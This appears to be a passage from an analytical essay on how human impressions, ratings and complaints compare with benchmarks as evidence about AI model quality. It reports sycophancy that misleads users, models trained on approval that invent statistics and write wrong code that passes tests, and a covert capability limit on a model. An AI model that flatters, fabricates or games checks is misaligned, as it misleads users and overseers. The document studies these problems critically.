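Willison (2025) concluded that OpenAI had trusted automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. But A/B tests also record impressions, so OpenAI was partly choosing between two groups of people who had used the model and disagreed about it.

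Anyone who treats impressions as the standard has to explain why the testers' unease should have outweighed the users' approval. OpenAI learned only afterwards that the testers were right, and it hasn't said how often testers feel uneasy about updates that then cause no trouble. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, notes that strange models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one. If testers object to half of all updates, one correct objection is weak evidence of good judgement. The testers also hadn't named the fault, so their unease gave OpenAI a reason to wait but no indication of what to fix.

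Data on real outcomes would not have settled the matter in time. OpenAI's closest proxy for outcomes was usage, and the A/B test looked favourable. Researchers would have had to follow users for much longer than the few days the model was live to show that it led them into bad decisions.

The episode raises a problem even for people who want several kinds of evidence, because OpenAI had several and they conflicted. OpenAI later judged the update against its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy. That document reflects a decision about what a good assistant is, which OpenAI could not have derived from user ratings.

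OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks and to give hands-on testing more weight. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also planned an early test phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. These changes make it easier for testers to stop a launch, but OpenAI didn't say how strong or how widely shared their unease would have to be.

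### Errors that raters miss

Nobody had marked GPT-4o's answers as right or wrong, so the episode can't show how closely approval matches accuracy. Researchers have studied that question using answers they could check for errors.

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked one group of online workers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and another group to mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. That could simply mean that people would rather have a flawed answer than none.

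A second experiment tested whether people notice the errors. Hidden instructions made the models write confidently or cautiously, and workers again marked the errors. They found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for confident texts. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. The researchers' own marks served as the answer key, so it was not independent of the people testing the idea. Still, a confident manner made the workers worse at finding errors even though they were told to look for them, which arena voters are not.

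Chatbot Arena votes favour correct answers, but not strongly. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much 29 properties, such as friendliness and the number of errors, affected votes on about 5,200 pairs of answers, which GPT-4-Turbo had labelled for those properties. With everything else equal, people preferred the answer with fewer severe errors 62.9% of the time, but moderate errors made little difference (52.5%). When a user's question expressed an opinion, voters favoured support for that opinion more than any other property. Voters also disliked answers that admitted the model's limits, though those answers may simply have been less useful.

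When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs, it preferred the answer with fewer severe errors 76.2% of the time. This comparison is unfair to the voters because GPT-4-Turbo had also labeled the errors. The researchers checked its work and agreed with about 85% of the errors it had listed. Any mistaken labels would make people look less sensitive to errors than they are.

A small preference for confident or agreeable answers matters more once developers train on it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models with automated rewards designed to imitate human approval, then paid people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

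| Task | What the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a long text | Predicted approval by readers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a long text | Predicted Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the training, people approved more of the models' answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. Each reading question had only two options, so someone who guessed would have approved about half of the wrong answers, but people who read the trained models' arguments approved more than that. The models sometimes invented statistics or quotations in these arguments. Their wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

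The experiment is much weaker evidence about training than about people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the program that scored the reading answers was never given the text they were about. The model being trained was given so little of the text that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its score mainly by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in the version based on Arena votes and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

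Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the original study with human judges. The faults explain why the original models became persuasive instead of accurate, but people still approved most of the persuasive wrong answers on the reading task. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training models on ordinary users' approval can mislead those users, and say this has already happened in commercial systems.

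### Advice that people like

Personal advice can't be scored against a set of correct answers, so researchers have looked at what people do after receiving it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of Reddit forum posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

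They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing chatbot rated their own behaviour about one point more "in the right" and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

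These people may not have been worse off. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts. A person who had done nothing wrong may have had good reason not to apologise, and the disapproving chatbot would have served that person badly.

The other two experiments are clearer, because participants imagined themselves in conflicts where Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. Those who read an endorsing reply rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right than those who read a critical one. Half of them apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 75% of those who had read the critical reply. Participants again rated the endorsing replies higher for quality, by 9% to 15% across the three experiments. If the Reddit readers were right, participants gave higher ratings to the advice that misled them.

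Few real chatbots disapprove of everything, so a neutral chatbot is a useful comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment with 1,099 people that included one. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used a neutral one. This only partly checks the earlier result, because willingness to apologise could change even if blame and perspective-taking did not. Still, it suggests that some of the earlier difference came from the disapproving chatbot.

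Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. One version put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no added instructions. They tested all four on benchmarks. Then 200 people, about 50 per version, each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one version. "Accuracy under pressure" in the table is how often a version still answered a factual question correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

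| Version | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Accuracy under pressure | Users' satisfaction, relative to the accuracy-first version (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0 |
| No added instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The version that held to the truth best was the least liked, and people also found it less respectful than the other three. If satisfaction were the criterion, the test of accuracy under pressure would count as a bad benchmark, because it ranked the least popular version first. Satisfaction also didn't distinguish the ordinary version from the strongly sycophantic one, although the sycophantic version gave up nearly all of its correct answers. The problem didn't show up on the standard knowledge benchmark either, where all four versions scored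 almost the same. A company with only these two measures would have been in much the same position as OpenAI in April 2025.

None of these people chose a wrong answer over a right one, because the policy questions had no correct answer and the accuracy scores came from separate tests with a simulated user. The instructions changed the model's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed. If so, a developer could keep the accuracy and improve the ratings by changing the tone.

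A second group of 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written. An automated grader rated their final drafts about equally good whichever version they had used, so sycophancy did not measurably harm the drafts. The tasks were easy, which makes this weak evidence about harder work.

### Time, tools and stakes

Someone who defends practitioner impressions can reply that these raters were hurried or had no reason to care. People who can check an answer, and who lose something if it is wrong, should be harder to fool.

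Wen and colleagues' evaluators had some of these advantages. They earned more for correct judgements, with up to $9 for a confident correct verdict on a program and only $1 for a confident wrong one. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, but still approved nearly half of the wrong ones. This counts against the idea that modest pay and basic tools are enough to prevent such mistakes. However, the evaluators had only three minutes for each reading question, which is very little for a text of several thousand words.

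The best support for giving people more time comes from how the reading benchmark was made. Three to five people read each text without a time limit, and their joint verdict determined the correct answers. Anyone who accepts the benchmark as a test of truth therefore already trusts careful human judgement. But these readers were answering a question about a text, and no model was trying to persuade them of the wrong answer.

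Neither Wen and colleagues nor Hosking and colleagues varied the time, tools or pay to see whether raters improved. Hosking and colleagues recommend trained and well-paid raters but didn't test the idea. In a simple, direct test, researchers could randomly give some raters three minutes and others an hour with the same wrong answers, then compare how many each group approved.

Higher stakes may not help with personal advice, because users often want to hear that they behaved well. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the effect on people's sense of being right was smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, but it persisted. The real conflicts also involved a long chat instead of a single reply, so the stakes may not explain the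 difference. The Reddit readers, who had nothing to gain from the verdict, were much harsher on the writers than the models were. This is a good reason to have someone else rate the advice, although an outsider also knows less about the conflict.

Warning people about sycophancy changed their ratings of a chatbot more reliably than it changed the chatbot's influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the same sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner above the chat that read "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Those who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and found it less objective. Their belief that they had been in the right fell by about 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be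 chance. The results can't rule out a fall as large as the drop in trust, so the two effects may differ less than the title suggests. Either way, the banner lowered ratings of a chatbot that had not changed, which is a problem for anyone using those ratings as a criterion.

Raters who say they care about facts may still approve of wrong answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 2023 data from 1,396 people who had stated their priorities and then rated answers from 21 models. On average, they rated the importance of factual accuracy at 89 out of 100. Yet features the survey had not mentioned, such as length and refusals, were linked to their ratings at least as strongly as rough measures of the qualities it did mention. People who put an attribute such as factual accuracy first tended to favour models that other participants had judged strong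 on it, but nobody checked the facts, so these people may have been rewarding answers that merely seemed accurate.

Asking a narrower question might help more. In another of Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' experiments, 391 people rated the support they received from a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one much higher for understanding and encouragement, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. A single overall rating would have hidden this difference. Cheng and colleagues did find higher ratings for quality, but "quality" is less specific, and they compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved.

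### Whether flattery wears off

Another reply is that people favor flattery in a single vote but grow tired of it over time. If so, evaluators could correct for this by asking them after a month rather than right away.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. For three weeks, those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot continued to find it more helpful than the other groups found theirs. They also felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than it did among people with the neutral chatbot.

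Meanwhile, they became slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people, rating it 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral chatbot. The difference is small, the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory, and these people didn't spend less time with others. If the effect is real, longer use of the chatbot slightly lowered users' satisfaction with their contact with other people but not their approval of the chatbot, so ratings of the chatbot would not reveal the harm.

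People also preferred the sycophantic chatbot when they could compare it directly with the alternatives. In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three kinds of chatbot and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

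Stronger flattery can backfire. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Trust and perceived competence did not simply rise with validation, and the extremely flattering replies did not necessarily seem warmer. Naveed and Fain similarly found that adding sycophancy to a model that already agreed with people most of the time did not raise its ratings.

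This may explain why ChatGPT's users turned against the April update so quickly, while people in the three-week trial stayed content. The update's flattery was blatant, and people could laugh at screenshots of other users' conversations. The trial's chatbot was polite and supportive, and each person saw only their own chats. Measuring long-term satisfaction may therefore expose a model that flatters too obviously but not one that quietly agrees. The trial's participants also used the chatbot they were given on a fixed schedule. If they had been free to stop, some might have abandoned a chatbot that never told them anything new, even though they rated it highly each time.

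## Memorable failures, expectations and complaints that a model got worse

Few users rate a model after every conversation. They form a general verdict from a handful of answers they remember and what they have heard about the model. A single bad answer can strongly affect that verdict, and so can the model name shown on the screen. Yet in 2025 and 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude noticed real faults that the company's own tests had missed.

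### From one answer to a general verdict

Someone who can solve college physics problems can almost certainly do arithmetic, so we can infer a lot about what a person can do from one answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make the same kind of inference about language models. They asked online participants how likely an unnamed model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

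Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that were likely to change them, and trained a program to predict when people would revise. The program predicted an average chance of revision of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the questions also seemed to matter. In one example, a wrong answer to a simple question about colour changed what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a right answer hardly affected it. This would be sensible if the model were a person, since someone who struggles with colours is unlikely to know much chemistry. Vafa and colleagues caution that the pattern doesn't always hold.

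Language models don't fit this pattern well. Meta's Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at plain arithmetic. It also kept track of players who swapped positions in a football match, then got a nearly identical problem wrong. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly.

Users' misplaced confidence can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who works out the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. A user who assumes the second model can do all mathematics gives it all three kinds of problem, and if these are equally common, a third of the answers are wrong. This user would be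 right to think the second model unreliable, even though it can answer everything the first one can.

Vafa and colleagues also report that larger models did worse when mistakes were penalized heavily, but the evidence is weak. They scored eight models on how well people's predicted confidence matched the models' answers. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, when confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones counted equally. It came last, with 0.379, when doubt about wrong answers counted 99 times as much, and the much smaller Alpaca came first with 0.392. The second score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong, so the gap between first and last is only about one percentage point of doubt.

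The scores are more informative about people. If GPT-4 got about three-quarters of the questions right, its two scores imply that people's confidence averaged 64% on the questions it got right and 63% on the ones it got wrong. Seeing one answer had barely helped them predict where GPT-4 would fail. However, most of these pairs were on unrelated subjects, and a person who used a model for a month would see many more answers.

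### An easy question that everyone remembers

In 2024, people shared screenshots of leading chatbots miscounting the r's in "strawberry" as two. Models process text as tokens rather than individual letters. The mistake has little effect on most work, but it is memorable, however rare, because anyone can check the answer in seconds and even a child can get it right.

Sharing makes the problem worse because people are more likely to post failures than successes. Suppose a model counts letters correctly 99% of the time and a million people each test it once. About 10,000 of them see it fail, and some post the result. The other 990,000 see a correct answer and have little reason to post it. Someone who reads the posts can learn that the failure happens, but not whether it happens in 1% of attempts or 50%.

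Users were still reporting miscounted letters in August 2026, according to The AI Downside's *‘It Invented the Feathers’* (2026), which collects a week of complaints from the forum Hacker News. The AI Downside exists to document AI's faults, and its collection can't establish an error rate. Miscounting letters is also a poor guide to a model's mathematical ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems.

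Some failures at easy tasks do matter. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants. Most of the feedback he had seen was negative. Few jobs involve counting letters, but a model has to understand every request it is given. A user who sees a model misread three simple requests therefore has some reason to expect it to misread a fourth, even if it scores well in mathematics.

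### What people expect to find

Users also bring expectations to a model, and hiding its name is the usual way to remove them. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 seemed to offer a good test. Users complained within hours that the new model was colder and more robotic than GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought the old model back a day after retiring it. An anonymous developer then built a website that showed people pairs of answers to the same prompt without identifying which model wrote each. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o*, a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5.

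The posted results don't show that the complaints were about the name. The people who posted them may differ from those who didn't. More importantly, the developer had told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise they would have been too easy to tell apart. Short answers were part of what people disliked about the new model. One user complained of getting a single businesslike sentence where the old model would have written a cheerful little paragraph. The website therefore hid some of the real difference between the models as well as their names.

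A larger comparison gave the opposite result. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, asked evaluators to talk to both models and choose between "Model A" and "Model B". They slightly preferred GPT-4o. Plushcap's *Bringing light to the GPT-4o vs. GPT-5 personality controversy* reports that the study included 490 evaluators and 850 interactions. Surge AI described GPT-4o as "a sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as "a polite professional". Many people who wanted GPT-4o back were probably right about which model they preferred.

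Neither comparison measures how much a model's name matters. To measure this, researchers could show the same two answers to three groups of people, with the correct names for the first group, swapped names for the second, and no names for the third. If the preferred answer changed with the names, reputation would be the cause.

Experiments with sham AI come closer to isolating the effect of expectation. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers told people that a system would adapt to their physiological signals while they solved word puzzles. This raised people's expectations of their own performance, and most of the increase remained after they had used the system. Their actual performance did not improve on average, although people who believed more strongly in the system improved more.

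*AI enhances our performance* (2023) found an effect on performance as well. People with a fake AI system did better and responded faster, even when the researchers had told them to expect poor performance from it. A modest description is therefore not enough to cancel the effect, and an evaluator needs a comparison group that gets sham help. Both experiments are a long way from a month of programming with a real model. They do show that people can sincerely report a benefit that comes from no AI at all. (Felt and measured speed with real tools are the subject of the next section.)

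Users' expectations can also rise until an unchanged model disappoints them. On Arena, unchanged models have received a growing share of "both are bad" votes, which suggests that this happens. A wave of complaints could start the same way, even if nothing has gone wrong.

### When Claude's users were right

By late August 2025, developers were sharing many examples of Claude writing poor code. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* recounts that some suspected Anthropic of throttling the model or quietly changing it. In September, Anthropic confirmed that quality had fallen and blamed three faults in the systems that run its models. In spring 2026, after weeks of complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code, Anthropic found three more causes, all in the software around the model. The details below come from *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and Anthropic's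 *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Dates | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Some requests went to servers meant for much longer texts | Weaker answers, often for a whole conversation |
| 25 August to 2 September 2025 | A wrong setting disturbed the choice of words | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, broken code |
| 25 August to 12 September 2025 | A compiler bug could drop the most likely next word | The same prompt might work once and then fail |
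| 4 March to 7 April 2026 | A lower default for how long Claude reasons | Answers that felt less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April 2026 | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices |
| 16 to 20 April 2026 | An instruction to write less | Worse code |

The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one user could keep getting bad responses while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

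Anthropic said its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another may be that an average over many requests can easily hide a fault that is obvious to the people affected. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model that is working properly gets 80% right. Chance alone typically moves that score by about 1.8 points. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server and the model fails all of them, the score falls by only 0.6 points. If 16% go to the wrong server and accuracy on those questions drops from 80% to 70%, the score falls by 1.6 points, still less than the typical chance variation.

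Better tests could have caught some of these bugs. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, noticed "the apparent absence of unit tests", small automatic checks on single parts of a program. Anthropic now runs quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers. But users' reports mattered at the time, because privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. In its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

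The 2026 faults also got past Anthropic's checks. At first, neither the staff's own use of Claude Code nor the evaluations reproduced the problems. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Users had revealed that something was wrong, but Anthropic needed an evaluation to identify this instruction as one of the causes.

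The lower reasoning setting is a different case because Anthropic already knew from testing that it made Claude slightly less intelligent. The company chose it because some users had complained that Claude thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Other users then complained that Claude felt less intelligent. Most people kept the new setting even after Anthropic made it more visible, which could mean that they were content or that they never looked. The complaints about intelligence matched the test results, so the dispute was over how much speed was worth, and users' preferences are a reasonable standard for that question.

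Some users backed their impressions with measurements, which are much easier to check than a feeling that Claude has become lazy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes how Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic found.

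Users were right that quality had fallen, but popular theories that Anthropic had secretly weakened the model were wrong. In 2026, people who used the same models through Anthropic's API, its direct connection for developers, were unaffected. A user who ran the same task in Claude Code and through the API could have found evidence that the problem was in Claude Code. The theories were partly true, because Anthropic had deliberately reduced how long Claude reasoned, although it told users about this in the product. One commenter suspected that Anthropic's real reason for clearing old reasoning was to save money. Outsiders can't rule this out, because the main evidence about Anthropic's motives is its own account.

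These incidents don't show that Claude's published benchmark scores were invalid. A launch-day score can measure the model fairly and still mislead a customer who receives a faulty version months later. The incidents are stronger evidence against the evaluations Anthropic was using to watch for such faults, because those evaluations were meant to find them.

### Complaints about other models

OpenAI had a less clear-cut case in autumn 2025, when users complained that its programming tool Codex was getting worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, describes how a group of engineers spent a week working only on these complaints. They sorted through more than 100 reports a day, put all OpenAI staff on the same version as customers, and tested each type of hardware. They found no single large fault, but older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made answers switch language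 mid-sentence had affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

Some of the decline came from how people used Codex. More sessions had grown so long that Codex had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, which made it less accurate each time. Users had also connected it to more outside tools. Many said tasks took longer, although the measured response time had improved. They may have been right, because the engineers found examples of the model retrying a task with longer and longer waits, which could make the whole task slower even if each response was faster.

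The engineers found no large fault, but that didn't mean they had found every fault. johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* gives a user's timeline of a problem that reached customers on 1 October, before the investigation, and remained after it. The user reported the cause with benchmarks on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day. This problem can't explain the earliest complaints, which dated from around a model launch on 15 September.

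Similar complaints continued in 2026. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that in May, Thibault Sottiaux (the "Tibo" of the earlier report) admitted that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 perform worse in Codex for two days.

In August, ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol suspected that a smaller model was answering them, and they turned out to be at least partly right. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted server data that listed GPT-5.5-mini as the model that had answered. A user in another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, wrote that the label on such answers still read "5.6 Sol used". A reply there, apparently from OpenAI's staff, said the team was looking into it. The first user saw the correct model return on 26 August. The server data was much stronger evidence than a complaint about dull answers would have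 been.

Companies also sometimes limit a model on purpose. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that in June 2026 Anthropic dropped a policy of covertly making the model less effective for certain AI research. The company had disclosed the policy in a technical document, but users got no notice from the model when it applied. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. A researcher who had suspected deliberate weakening that month would have been right, so companies' denials in other cases deserve some checking.

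Other waves of complaints remain unexplained. In September, praise for GPT-6 Astra gave way to complaints within days. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), on the Chinese site 凤凰网, notes that this happens to some degree after every major release. Some users found that an update helped but didn't end the problem. Others used a website that tries to identify the model from the random numbers it gives when prompted, since each model tends to favour certain numbers.

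Google's Gemini drew similar complaints that autumn. Walker (2026) reported in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* that, in a reader poll with more than 1,200 votes, just over 60% said Gemini had become worse in recent months and just under 20% disagreed. Respondents chose whether to take part, and the poll asked whether they felt that Gemini had "gotten worse" after the same site had covered claims that it was getting "dumber". The poll did not identify any fault. One reader estimated that answers had become about five times less comprehensive, a claim that Google or anyone with old conversations could check.

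### How much a surge of complaints proves

Most of the waves of complaints above led someone to a real fault, but they are not a representative sample. People write about complaints that turn out to be justified, while many others fade without an investigation. The value of a new surge as evidence of a fault depends on how often faults occur and how often people complain when nothing is wrong.

Suppose a real fault is present in 5% of weeks. Complaints surge in 60% of those weeks and in 20% of ordinary weeks, perhaps because a rival has released a better model or a screenshot has spread. These figures are invented. In 1,000 weeks, there would be 50 with a fault, of which 30 have a surge, and 950 without one, of which 190 have a surge. The chance that a surge reflects a fault is then:

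30 / (30 + 190) = 0.14, or 14%

A surge nearly triples the chance of a fault, from 5% to 14%, but six in seven surges are still false alarms. A week without a surge lowers the chance to about 2.6% but doesn't rule out a fault, because 20 of the 50 faults cause no surge.

The answer depends heavily on the first figure. The two Claude incidents lasted about 12 weeks in total, so if they were the only ones in a year, a fault was present in nearly a quarter of weeks. If the figure were 25% instead of 5%, the same surge would mean a 50% chance of a fault. But 25% is probably too high for an average product, because Claude's incidents are well known because they were bad, and the first affected few requests for most of its duration.

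The number of complaints is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who complain read one another's posts. If fifty users start looking for mistakes after seeing the same thread, their complaints are not independent. Specific evidence, such as examples that others can reproduce, is worth more. Suppose users post such examples in 40% of weeks with a fault and 2% of ordinary weeks. The examples would appear in 20 of the 50 faulty weeks and 19 of the 950 ordinary ones, so a week in which they appeared would have a 51% chance of having a fault. Anthropic said in its 2026 report that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples helped make it possible to find and fix the problems.

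Even a 14% chance of a fault can justify an investigation. If an investigation always finds a fault when there is one, it is worthwhile on average when the benefit of finding a fault is at least about seven times the effort of investigating. A few days of engineers' time is a small loss compared with weeks of bad answers for thousands of customers. But a 14% chance would be a poor reason to declare a benchmark invalid or switch to another model.

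Investigating complaints that a model got worse requires earlier answers to compare with today's. A company can keep a set of realistic tasks, including long sessions and sessions that resume after a break, along with the answers its product gave when it was working well. When complaints surge, it can rerun the tasks on the version customers use and ask people to judge the old and new answers without knowing which is which. Customers can do the same on a smaller scale with prompts from their own work.

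## What people report about their own productivity

People who report how much time AI saved them have to imagine how long the work would have taken without it. They can't redo the same work without AI to check, whereas a user who suspects that a model has got worse can rerun an old prompt and compare the answers. Researchers have checked reports of time saved against measured times in one small group of programmers, whose estimates were badly wrong. Anthropic has since used similar reports from its own staff to help decide whether new models need stronger safeguards.

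### METR's trial of early 2025

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran a randomised trial of AI tools available from February to June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

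The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with generative AI forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

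Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. Before the study, they expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so it only just excludes no effect. The evidence that the developers were wrong is much stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down, because a 20% saving is far outside that interval. (The raw averages differed by 34%. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts, and 19% is the figure after adjusting for this.)

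These developers were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. The developers also reported the actual times themselves, usually with a screen recording that the researchers could check. People can evidently record how long a job took fairly well and still misjudge how AI affected it.

Suppose a task took 100 minutes with AI. A developer who believes AI cut the time by 20% must think the task would have taken 125 minutes without it. The trial's estimate implies about 84 minutes. The developer knows roughly how long the task took with AI, and the error is in their estimate of the time without it, which is about 50% too high.

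### Why saved effort can feel like saved time

Becker and colleagues labelled what the developers did in the screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them, and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

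Waiting for a draft or checking it is often less tiring than writing the code. If people judge the length of a job partly by how hard they worked, an easier two hours will feel shorter than a demanding hour and a half. The Harvard physics students made a related mistake when they interpreted extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Some developers told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor, but the researchers list "trading speed for ease" among the factors whose role in the slowdown is unclear. The developers' estimate afterwards was close to their forecast, so expectation could also explain the error, as in the experiments with sham AI.

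A developer who finishes the day less tired has benefited, and may be right to prefer working with AI. But if the developer's estimate of time saved mostly reflects how much effort the work took, it would mislead an employer who buys the tool to finish projects sooner.

Becker and colleagues also treat the slowdown in the trial as some evidence that AI was less capable in practice than its benchmark scores suggested. In their early experiments, AI agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or important tests. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would miss these omissions. Someone validating such a benchmark against the developers' impressions would have found that the two agreed, because both were too optimistic.

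### Why the slowdown is not a current estimate

The 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for today's tools. Becker and colleagues warned in 2025 that later models might speed up the same developers, and that people working on new projects or unfamiliar code might already benefit. Developers have since moved to AI agents that can carry out much longer tasks.

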